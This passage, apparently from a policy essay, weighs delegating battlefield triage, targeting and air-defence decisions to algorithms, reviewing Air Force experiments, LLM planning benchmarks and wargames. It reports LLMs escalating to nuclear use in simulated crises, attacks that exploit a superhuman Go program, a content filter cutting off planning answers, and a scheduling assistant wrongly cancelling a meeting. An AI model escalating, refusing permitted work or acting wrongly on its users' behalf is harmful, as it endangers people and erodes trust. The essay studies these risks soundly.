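A better trial would vary accuracy and priorities separately. Researchers could build four algorithms, two with accurate survival estimates and two with inaccurate ones. In each pair, one algorithm would match the medic's priorities and the other would not. If medics preferred the inaccurate algorithm that matched their priorities to the accurate one that didn't, an army could not treat their trust as a sign of quality.

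The medics would need to know they were dealing with software and be free to keep each decision or pass it to a human colleague. They should work under realistic pressure during a field exercise, see the simulated results of their decisions, and repeat the exercise over several months. Researchers could then measure how often medics delegated and whether they stopped trusting the inaccurate algorithms as errors accumulated.

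The exercise should mix contested cases with cases that have agreed answers, so that researchers can check whether delegation improves decisions. If medics working alone got 80 per cent of the agreed cases right and delegation raised this to 85, a trial would need about 900 agreed cases under each arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With 64 medics, each would face about 14 agreed cases under each arrangement, or rather more if some medics make many more mistakes than others. This would take longer than a forced choice between two algorithms, but a programme that has already run trials in two countries could easily run it.

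In the contested cases, where decisions could not be scored against correct answers, researchers could still check whether the algorithm had broken the law or chosen an option that was worse in every respect. They could also give each medic all the facts a week later and ask her, with no deadline, whether she agreed with what it had done in her place. The algorithm would have represented her well if she usually agreed, though another competent medic might still think it had treated the wrong man. Frequent disagreement would mean it had failed her, even if she had trusted it completely during the exercise.

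## How good are algorithms at tactical choices under uncertainty and time pressure?

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) that compare software with battle managers on the same tactical problems. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In each experiment, several software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one kind of decision. In the published results, the tools are much faster than the battle managers, but it is harder to tell whether the tools make better plans.

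### The DASH experiments

The first experiment, in spring 2025, tested software tools for deciding which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against something that had appeared on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools, then faced similar ones with them. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh, and the software's error rate was about the same as theirs. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone worked without the tools first. Giving half the battle managers the tools at the start would have shown how much.

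The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

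Some of the software's fast plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true, since human staff also propose plans that don't work.

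Subtle errors use up some of the time saved, because someone has to find them. Suppose a tool produces ten plans in eight seconds, 70 per cent of them workable, and an officer needs a minute to check each one. Producing and checking all ten takes just over ten minutes, compared with the staff's 16. If she checks them in turn and stops at the first workable plan, she needs about a minute and a half on average. If she has no time to check any, she has a 30 per cent chance of ordering an attack that won't work.

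A long list of plans is also less useful than it looks. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, so a battle manager would see only the top-ranked ones. If the software has overlooked cloud cover, every plan that uses an infrared weapon may fail.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most impressive figures. People and tools planned whole courses of action, such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans. The tools took less than a minute, and people took about 19 minutes.

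This compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance, which favours the software. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being workable, the luckiest tool would score about 90 per cent. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 97 and 48, but the people had other disadvantages. Ohlund listed several in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them under pressure. The winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. Ohlund said none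 of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The organisers' simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so they had to introduce it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The third experiment was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake that spoiled plans in the second.

The published accounts say little about who judged the plans. Henley mentions an "assessment team" in the first experiment, and Breaking Defense reports that "the Air Force evaluated" the plans in the third. Neither says whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how often judges disagreed about the same plan. These details matter because the Air Force was also promoting the project. Outside officers could have judged the plans mixed together, without knowing the source of each.

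The judges also assessed only whether a plan would work. Two workable plans can put very different numbers of aircrew and civilians at risk, and good commanders may disagree about which is better. The score of 97 per cent doesn't measure how the software would choose between them.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. One captain said that a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. But when tools are linked, a mistake in one carries through to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the plan, only 73 per cent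 of plans will be sound. The Air Force's framework has 13 steps between a problem and an executable plan. Even if each step were right 97 per cent of the time, a third of the plans would contain a mistake.

According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund wants future experiments to include problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would make DASH more like contested decisions, but the judges would need a standard other than whether a plan works.

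### How a language model writes a plan

A language model can write a military plan if it is given the situation, the relevant doctrine and a list of permitted orders. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built an early system of this kind, *COA-GPT*, at the US Army's research laboratory. They gave GPT-4 Turbo short extracts on forms of attack and defence, the mission, the position of every known unit, and the coordinates of four bridges. The model wrote several plans, each with a name, a purpose and one order for every friendly unit. An order could send a unit to a point, fighting any enemy it met on the way, or tell it to attack a particular enemy unit. A commander could then pick a plan and ask for changes in ordinary language.

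The researchers tested the plans in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to represent tanks, infantry and aircraft. Without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the task. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of an expert player's average score.

However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods. Its units had to follow their first orders for the whole battle, while the human expert and the other programs could keep issuing new ones. The enemy was also simple. It moved to fixed positions at the river crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol.

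The scoring contained a value judgment that commanders might dispute. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed, lost 10 for each friendly unit lost, and gained more for crossing bridges. If two plans got the same number of units across, one that destroyed ten enemy units and lost five would score higher than one that destroyed four and lost none. A commander who expected to fight again the next day might well prefer the second plan. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that software rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat mistakes of attrition warfare.

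Newer systems check more of the plan before a human sees it. *IFPV* (2026) describes one that makes a language model work within limits on space, resources and coordination between units. It then runs candidate plans through a demanding simulation and uses the measured results to improve them. This can catch a plan that sends a unit somewhere it can't reach. But a simulation that leaves out cloud can't show that cloud would make an infrared weapon less effective.

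Staffs also have to define the problem before they write a plan, and research on automated planning has often neglected such steps, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). Language models are noticeably weaker at this stage. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. The models had to set out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, as a staff would before proposing a course of action. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another AI model graded the answers against them.

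The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. The 16 models in the main comparison met 58 per cent of requirements when a document stated the answer, but only 33 per cent when they had to infer it. They were especially weak at identifying what the commander would need to know and when she would have to decide. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which a human checker may find harder to notice than doubtful statements. The models' answers typically contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance as harmful, such as treating an uncertain attribution as fact.

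These figures don't show that the models are worse than people, because no human staff wrote answers for comparison. The grading was also partly a matter of opinion. When four qualified planners marked a sample, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Fable 5.1 also failed in a way that no score for planning skill would predict, because its content filter cut off every answer on one crisis and four out of five on another. That is often enough that a staff relying on it would need a second system.

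The 62 per cent is not directly comparable with the 97 per cent in the Air Force's experiment, because the tasks and marking differed. Still, software probably does better when people have defined the problem and cleaned up the data for it.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of fictional countries, mainly to see whether they escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national-security experts. Teams of experts played through a US-China crisis, and the models simulated the discussions and choices of similar teams. The models' choices were fairly similar to the experts' overall, but the models could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference. This suggests that describing a commander's character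 may be an unreliable way to steer a model, although such descriptions worked better in the short triage scenarios used for In the Moment.

The same model can also give different advice about the same crisis. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked five models to respond in their own words to a military crisis, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness that models normally use when generating text. Engineers can switch off this randomness, but officers will still word their reports differently. If a model advised holding fire in 70 per cent of its answers and firing in the rest, two units reporting the same situation would get conflicting advice 42 per cent of the time.

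Deadlines can change a model's behaviour too. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In nearly all of his 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was restrained and tended to lose when the game had no fixed end, but it escalated sharply and won far more often in games with a known deadline.

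Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns left in the game, not the time the model had for each decision. A losing player has a reason to take more risk on the last turn, so the escalation may have been a sensible response to the rules. It might also reflect the many stories about ultimatums in the models' training data. With only 21 games spread over three models and several scenarios, it is hard to say how large the effect is or what causes it.

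Tactical software might change its choice just because it is told there is "one minute left", even when the deadline should make no difference. Engineers could easily test this by giving the medic's tablet the same two casualties with a deadline of one minute, ten minutes or none, and stating each time that waiting would not change either man's chances. If the choice of who gets the blood changed with the deadline, the wording would be affecting the tablet's decision.

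Strategic games can reveal general habits like this one, but they can't give an error rate for tactical decisions. A national leader bargains with an opponent who reads each move as a signal, whereas a ship's crew facing a missile has nothing to negotiate and the medic allocating blood has no opponent. The games also have no agreed right answers. If a model is more aggressive than the experts, that is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the experts chose better.

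### When simple rules beat experts

Even a simple algorithm, such as one that adds up points for a few warning signs, can make better predictions than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical formulas predicted people's behaviour at least as well as clinicians did. William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

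Formulas do well partly because they weigh the same facts the same way each time. Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) that a formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgments often predicted better than the clinician did. This supports part of the idea behind In the Moment. A copy of the surgeon might estimate survival more accurately than she does because it never gets tired. But Goldberg's finding applies only to her survival estimates, which engineers can check against outcomes, as he checked his formula against actual diagnoses.

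These results depend on people learning how cases turned out, and on similar cases coming up again. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn its patterns. A lack of past outcomes is therefore a reason to doubt a confident officer's intuition as well as a problem for the formula.

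Algorithms should be fairly good at estimating whether a wounded soldier will survive, because hospitals treat thousands of similar injuries and record who dies. Armies can also fire a weapon repeatedly at the same kind of target in different weather, so a formula should be good at predicting hits, at least until the enemy changes its armour or jamming.

Recognising friendly aircraft in combat is harder because there are few engagements to learn from. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 were mistakes. Even if those 11 were a random sample of future engagements, that result would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Tests with friendly aircraft can narrow that range, but only for the situations the testers think of.

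The choice between a frontal attack and a flanking move barely meets the condition, because each battle happens once, with one plan, and nobody finds out how the other plan would have gone. A simulator can run the battle 10,000 times, but every run relies on its designers' assumptions about the enemy. Judging how many civilian deaths a target would justify doesn't meet the condition, no matter how many strikes an army records.

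Even where a formula is usually better than an expert, it can leave out a rare fact that should decide the case. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knew about the leg would overrule the formula. In ordinary life this is a weak argument for relying on experts, because they tend to overrule formulas too often. It is stronger in war, where a bridge on the map may have been destroyed an hour ago.

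### Why good test results can collapse in the field

An algorithm with the right priorities can still make bad choices when conditions change. Suppose engineers built the medic's tablet from the records of soldiers who reached an operating theatre within an hour, and enemy air defences now keep the helicopters away for half a day. The first soldier's chance of surviving with the blood falls from 40 per cent to 15. The second soldier's chance falls from 80 per cent to 70 with the blood, and from 50 to 40 without it. The expected number of survivors is now 0.55 if the first soldier gets the blood and 0.70 if the second does. The surgeon who wanted the most survivors would switch to the second soldier, but the tablet would still select the first because it uses the old odds.

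Testers can check whether the software fails in unfamiliar conditions by keeping some conditions out of the records engineers use to build it. If those records come from summer operations with quick evacuation, the test should include winter operations with slow evacuation. An average score on cases like those in the records would hide the weakness.

An enemy is worse than a change of weather because it looks for the cases in which the software fails. Suppose a program recognises vehicles in 98 per cent of test images and fails on the 2 per cent taken from one unusual angle. If the enemy learns that angle and can approach from it, the program may fail almost every time. Paul Scharre recounts simpler tricks in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). After engineers trained a detection system on US Marines walking around, the Marines got past it by turning somersaults or hiding under a cardboard box.

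Great skill doesn't remove such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders that a decent amateur would avoid, rather than by playing Go well. Ordinary games had shown little sign of this flaw, and people could learn to exploit it too.

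Planning software has barely faced opponents of this kind. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) reports a small test with 50 artificial scenarios. When the simulated enemy drew eight possible responses and used the best, the planner's win rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent, so its failures more than doubled. A more elaborate planner, in which several programs proposed plans and revised them after criticism, also won 82 per cent. A real enemy would have more than eight possible responses, and if it captured a copy of the software, it would have months to study it.

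Using the same model everywhere makes each of its weaknesses more dangerous. Suppose 100 officers each make the wrong choice in 5 per cent of situations, independently of one another. In any one situation, about five of them will be wrong, and the chance that 20 or more are wrong together is less than one in a million. If all 100 instead rely on the same software with the same error rate, and all enter the same facts, the average number of mistakes is unchanged, but in one situation out of 20 all of them will be wrong and the force can lose everywhere at once.

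Buying from several companies would help only if their products made different mistakes. The trick that beat KataGo also worked against other strong Go programs, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. An army could measure the overlap in mistakes by giving every product the same hard cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

When units share software, one update can correct a mistake in all of them, but someone has to notice the mistake first. That is easier when 100 officers judge for themselves, because the 95 who are right can alert the other five. Identical tablets all give the same wrong answer, so they appear to confirm one another.

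## When is delegating better than waiting, a fixed rule or a coin toss?

An algorithm that makes mistakes is still worth using if every alternative is worse. An army usually has three alternatives: wait for a human who decides late, follow a fixed rule such as "hold fire" or "treat the worst injured first", or choose at random. It can compare all four options by their expected loss, which is the average harm each would cause compared with making the best choice at once:

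expected loss = (chance of a wrong choice × harm from a wrong choice) + harm from delay

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. The test separates missed faults from false alarms, because their consequences can be very different, and accounts for how common faults are.

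### A triage case

The numbers in this example are invented. A medic has two casualties and one unit of blood. Experts with enough time would agree on who should get it, so giving it to the other casualty counts as a wrong choice. A wrong choice causes 0.3 extra deaths on average, and each minute of delay adds 0.01. A surgeon can answer by radio, but only after ten minutes.

| Option | Chance of a wrong choice | Harm from wrong choices | Harm from delay | Expected loss (lives) |
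|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, after ten minutes | 5% | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| Tablet, now | 15% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| "Treat the worst injured first" | 30% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |

The tablet is the best option here, even though it is wrong three times as often as the surgeon. But if the casualties are stable and each minute of delay causes only 0.001 expected deaths, the surgeon's expected loss falls to 0.025 and the medic should wait for her. The tablet and the surgeon are equally good options when each minute causes 0.003 expected deaths, though the medic may know the actual rate only roughly.

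The tablet's error rate is uncertain too. Suppose it was wrong in 15 per cent of tests, but there is an even chance that field conditions differ enough to make it wrong 55 per cent of the time. Its average error rate is then 35 per cent and its expected loss is 0.105, worse than the fixed rule's. Doubt about an error rate tends to count against new software, because software that did well in tests has much more room to get worse than to get better. An army that cares most about avoiding disasters might prefer the rule even if the tablet were slightly better on average.

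### An engagement case

An air-defence crew can shoot at a friendly aircraft or fail to shoot at a missile, so the best option also depends on what share of the tracks are missiles. In this example, also invented, a missile that gets through kills 20 people, and shooting down a friendly aircraft kills its crew of two. The software fails to fire at 2 per cent of missiles and fires at 5 per cent of friendly aircraft. An officer who checks each track makes either mistake only 1 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of the missiles hit before he finishes.

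If half the tracks are missiles, 0.25 lives are lost per track when the software decides, 3.1 when the officer decides, 5.5 with a coin toss and 10 with holding fire. The officer would do better than the software only if fewer than about 1.4 per cent of missiles hit before he finished checking.

If only one track in 1,000 is a missile, the average number of lives lost per track is 0.02 when the ship holds fire, 0.026 when the officer decides and 0.10 when the software decides, because nearly everything the software shoots at is friendly. The software does better than holding fire once more than about 1 track in 200 is a missile. If the other aircraft are airliners with 200 people on board, about a third of the tracks would have to be missiles before the software did better. That is a good reason to switch off automatic firing in a crowded strait, as Aegis allows.

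Every death counts equally in both examples. An officer who thinks that killing a friend is worse than failing to stop an enemy would require a larger share of the tracks to be missiles before he used the software, and the calculation can't prove him wrong.

### Waiting for a limited time

The medic has options besides waiting for the surgeon and ignoring her. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) gives a way to compare plans that pass a decision from one decision-maker to another. A plan's value depends on how good each one's decisions are, how likely each is to answer by a given time, and how much harm waiting does. A plan can also include a step that gives them more time to decide.

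In the triage case, the medic could call the surgeon and let the tablet decide if she hasn't answered after two minutes. If there is an 80 per cent chance that she answers after one minute, and each minute of delay loses 0.01 lives on average, the expected loss is 0.033 lives, which is lower than if the tablet decided at once.

A time limit is useful only if the software's decision is better than waiting longer. Scerri and his colleagues learned this from software assistants that arranged meetings for their research group. At first the assistants waited indefinitely for their users to reply, while colleagues sat in meeting rooms. The researchers then let the software decide after five minutes, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Buying time can also go wrong, as when another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

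### Values, accuracy and reach

Everyone would agree that the tablet's mistakes in the triage case are mistakes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* deals with an AI that may be better informed than the person delegating to it but have different goals.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob, who knows one value that is not in the box, can decide for her. If he wanted exactly what she wants, his knowledge would raise her average to 2.33. But half the time he values whatever is in the box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. Her average is then only about 1.92 if he decides, so she should decide for herself.

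To delegate every possible decision to the tablet, the surgeon needs what the paper calls total trust in it, even if it has exactly the right values. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the tablet's estimate of a quantity is at least some amount, her own estimate becomes at least that amount too. This applies to everything the tablet might have to estimate, including survival, fuel and the enemy's plans. If she would doubt it on even one subject, there is some decision she should make herself.

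If the tablet's values might differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning the tablet's beliefs and values, the tablet must rank the two actions the same way, which requires almost perfect alignment.

Delegating a defined class of decisions requires much less. In the paper's example, a woman thinks rain is as likely as not and must accept or refuse a bet on it. A very underconfident forecaster puts the chance at 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. She should let him decide, whatever the bet costs, because he never does worse than she would and sometimes does better. But if she knew his forecast, she would disagree with some of his choices. When he says 60 per cent, she would know that rain was certain and would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar, but he would refuse it.

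For a class of gambles that a person can accept or refuse, the paper defines the expected loss from a way of deciding, D, as

L(D) = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g)

Here π(ω) is how likely she thinks each state of the world is, g(ω) is what she gains or loses from a gamble in that state, and μ describes how often she expects to face each gamble. The integral covers only mistakes, such as accepting a losing gamble or refusing a winning one. If the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when its loss is no greater than hers. An army could in principle do this calculation for blood allocation within one unit, but not for "any decision a medic might face", because nobody knows how often each decision will come up.

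An agent's reach, meaning the actions open to it, changes which problems it faces. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and are equally good judges, but Alice can choose from three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. The average gain per box is 0.67 for her three and 1.9 for his five. Greater reach can also make things worse. A captain who trusts his automatic defences may sail closer to a hostile coast, where there are more airliners than there were in the software's tests.

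The framework assumes that both the person and the AI have stable beliefs and values and choose accordingly. According to the paper, AI systems often don't. Some language models, for example, changed their advice when researchers reworded the question. The paper also suggests that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, but that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Armies mostly want help with high-stakes decisions, so they would have to do most of this learning in exercises.

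### Practical arguments for delegating

The most obvious argument for delegation is that people die while others are deciding. This argument is strong when a soldier is bleeding but weaker for many air strikes, because watching for longer can save lives. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command said his forces had not had time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning who is usually in an area and when. A computer cannot speed this up, because observers have to wait while people go about their day.

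Supporters reply that software saves time on other tasks, leaving more for watching. Stewart and Hinds think this is too simple, because planners who skip the earlier steps understand the situation less well. They are probably right about planning, but software that sorted video faster could still give an analyst another hour to watch a house. The benefit depends on whether the force uses that hour to watch the house or to plan another strike. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that forces will have less room for deliberation if they start to measure success by the speed and scale of targeting.

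Armies also have too few experts to put one beside every casualty. *In the Moment* (2022), a call for bids from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, argues that algorithms could lighten the load on people who must make many decisions quickly. The best objection is that a novice would struggle to notice when the tablet is wrong, and that a printed rule needs no expert either. In the triage case, the tablet saves 0.045 more lives per decision than the rule, but only if its error rate in the field is close to the one in tests. The call for bids also points out that insurance can cover some of the harm when a self-driving car decides differently than its owner would have, and that military decisions have no equivalent.

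Software doesn't get tired or frightened as soldiers do. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, wants governments to judge these weapons by how well they prevent mistaken attacks rather than by whether a human controls each step. Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that experienced operators could use them to make the use of force more ethical.

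In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a friendly-fire incident from 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide in close combat, where enemies hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

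His experience shows that a good officer with good information can be wrong, but not whether a machine would have been wrong more often. Marta Bo, replying to Heller, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. Removing emotion doesn't guarantee restraint either, because although fear makes some soldiers shoot too soon, horror makes others refuse to shoot. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide.

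Software also treats similar cases the same way, which people often fail to do. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the laws of war better than people do. One reason for such a view is that soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill, and a weapon that always fires when the law permits would not.

Consistency can also be unfair. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes how some people can lose out repeatedly when many decision-makers rely on the same software. The choice of software may also be arbitrary, since equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses the objection that a decision is hard to justify if it depends on which of several equally defensible models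 an institution happened to use. For example, a soldier might be denied blood that another model would have given him, and this would be hard to justify to his father.

### An opponent who automates

A force may feel it has to delegate because its opponent already has. Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states may hand over authority in advance if they fear losing a war too quickly to make a considered decision. He is writing about nuclear weapons, but a ship's captain could have the same fear. Horowitz also sees reason for optimism because armed forces want systems that work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't work.

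The best objection to delegating is that two systems can each work as designed and still produce a disaster together. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms rapidly traded falling shares back and forth. Each was built to avoid losses, but together they made prices swing more violently. Human investors then made the crash worse by selling.

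Suppose two warships face each other for 100 days, and each ship's sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of wrongly reporting an attack. If both ships return fire automatically, there is about an 18 per cent chance that they will exchange fire by mistake. If people on board would catch nine out of ten false alarms in time, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Each captain might still prefer automatic fire, because a ship that waits could be sunk. Both would be safer if neither automated, but neither can easily check what software the other is running.

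This objection applies much more to returning fire than to shooting down missiles. A missile's speed sets the deadline for stopping it, and an interceptor fired over open water on a false alarm may hit nothing. But a ship that fires back at another ship usually has no such deadline. A navy could therefore automate its missile defence and leave the decision to return fire to people. Horowitz suggests that states agree to share information about incidents involving autonomous systems and about the systems themselves, in an agreement modelled on the Cold War one about incidents at sea. That would help after a near miss, but probably not in the seconds while it was happening.

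### Why not toss a coin?

If experts disagree because several options are equally acceptable, tossing a coin is as good as any algorithm and just as fast. It also needs no training data, and an enemy can't learn to predict it. An algorithm is worth having in these cases only if it offers something a coin toss doesn't.

A tablet could exclude unacceptable options. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that research funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, set a minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it. The paper warns that such a lottery can pick one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. The tablet would therefore also have to remove any option that is clearly worse than another.

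Minimum standards can also cause problems. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that with existing designs, a tiny change to one reviewer's score can turn a guaranteed selection into a lottery among all the applicants. It proposes making each applicant's chance of selection rise gradually with their score. But all this supports software that filters the options and then draws lots, which is much simpler than software that imitates a surgeon.

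Consistency is useful when other people have to plan around a decision. A helicopter crew, for example, needs to know which kind of casualty will come first. Consistency can be a weakness against an enemy, since a patrol that always takes the route the software ranks highest is easy to ambush. Software can log a coin toss as easily as any other decision, so either method can give investigators a useful record.

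Chance may also be fairer. Jain and her colleagues borrow this argument from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, giving it to one outright ignores the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance. Broome thought someone with a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance, so he favoured lotteries that give better odds to people with stronger claims. Hospitals have used lotteries to allocate scarce Covid-19 treatments.

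Broome's lottery could decide which of the two soldiers gets the unit of blood they both need. The blood would raise the first soldier's chance of survival by 40 points and the second soldier's by 30. If the strength of a claim is how much the blood would help, the first soldier should have a 57 per cent chance of getting it. The expected number of survivors is then about 0.86, compared with 0.9 if he always gets it. But if the strength of a claim is the chance of surviving with the blood, the second soldier should be twice as likely to get it as the first. Someone still has to decide how to measure the strength of a claim, and the two surgeons could easily disagree about that too.

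Neither surgeon thinks the two options are equally good. Compared with each surgeon's preferred option, a coin toss reduces expected survivors by 0.05 by the first surgeon's standard and lowers the chance of saving at least one man by 5 percentage points by her colleague's. A coin toss is a compromise between them, and both losses are fairly small. If each minute of delay reduces expected survivors by 0.01, the first surgeon should prefer an immediate coin toss to getting her own way after more than five minutes of argument.

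An algorithm tuned to the commander can carry out the wishes of the person with the authority to decide, which a coin can't do. This is In the Moment's best reply to the coin-toss argument, but it depends on how well the algorithm matches her choices. When there are two options, a coin matches anyone's choice half the time. On moral questions, the method that Adams and colleagues built for several attributes at once beat a coin by only about nine cases in a hundred.

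The commander also needs a reason for her priorities, such as a mission in which losing both men would be much worse than losing one. If she has no reason, tuning the tablet to her priorities amounts to tossing a coin once and applying the result to every casualty, which is less fair than tossing it again each time.

### Disagreement as a reason to pause

Experts may disagree because nobody knows enough yet, and a quick check may then be more useful than any way of breaking the tie. Suppose a closer examination would show that the first soldier's chance of surviving with the blood is either 25 or 55 per cent, with each result equally likely. Both surgeons would give the blood to the second soldier if it is 25, but they would still disagree if it is 55. By the standard of the surgeon who wants to save the most lives, the examination raises the expected number of survivors from 0.9 to 0.925.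 If each minute of delay lowers that number by 0.01, the examination is worth doing as long as it takes less than two and a half minutes.

Software could give the same kind of warning. Jain and colleagues cite proposals that a program should make no prediction about a person when equally good models disagree. A tablet could run several models and call the surgeon only when their answers differed. She would then spend her time on the cases where the choice of model mattered most.

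Agreement among sources doesn't make a decision safe. All of Ramos's sources agreed, and his men still fired at the wrong place. A rule to pause only when sources disagree would not have made them pause. Before relying on agreement, an officer should ask whether the sources could all be making the same mistake, for example because they are all watching the same distant figures through smoke.

Pausing also has advantages unrelated to the disagreement. Stewart and Hinds point out that extra time lets a force bring up other units or warn civilians to take shelter. If a commander is unsure about a strike, an hour's delay might produce an option that nobody disputes.

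Waiting is impossible when the harm will happen before new information can arrive and nobody can slow it down. This is true of a sea-skimming missile a few seconds from a ship, but not of a truck that a drone can follow for another hour, even if the operators feel rushed. A medic can often gain several minutes by pressing on a wound. If that fails and the radio is dead, he has to choose at once which soldier gets the blood. Either choice produces at least 0.8 expected survivors, compared with 0.5 if neither soldier gets it.

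## What does the law allow, and who answers for the decision?

The law lets the medic give the blood to either soldier, but its rules for attacks are stricter. Most of these rules are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its three basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### Three duties in an attack

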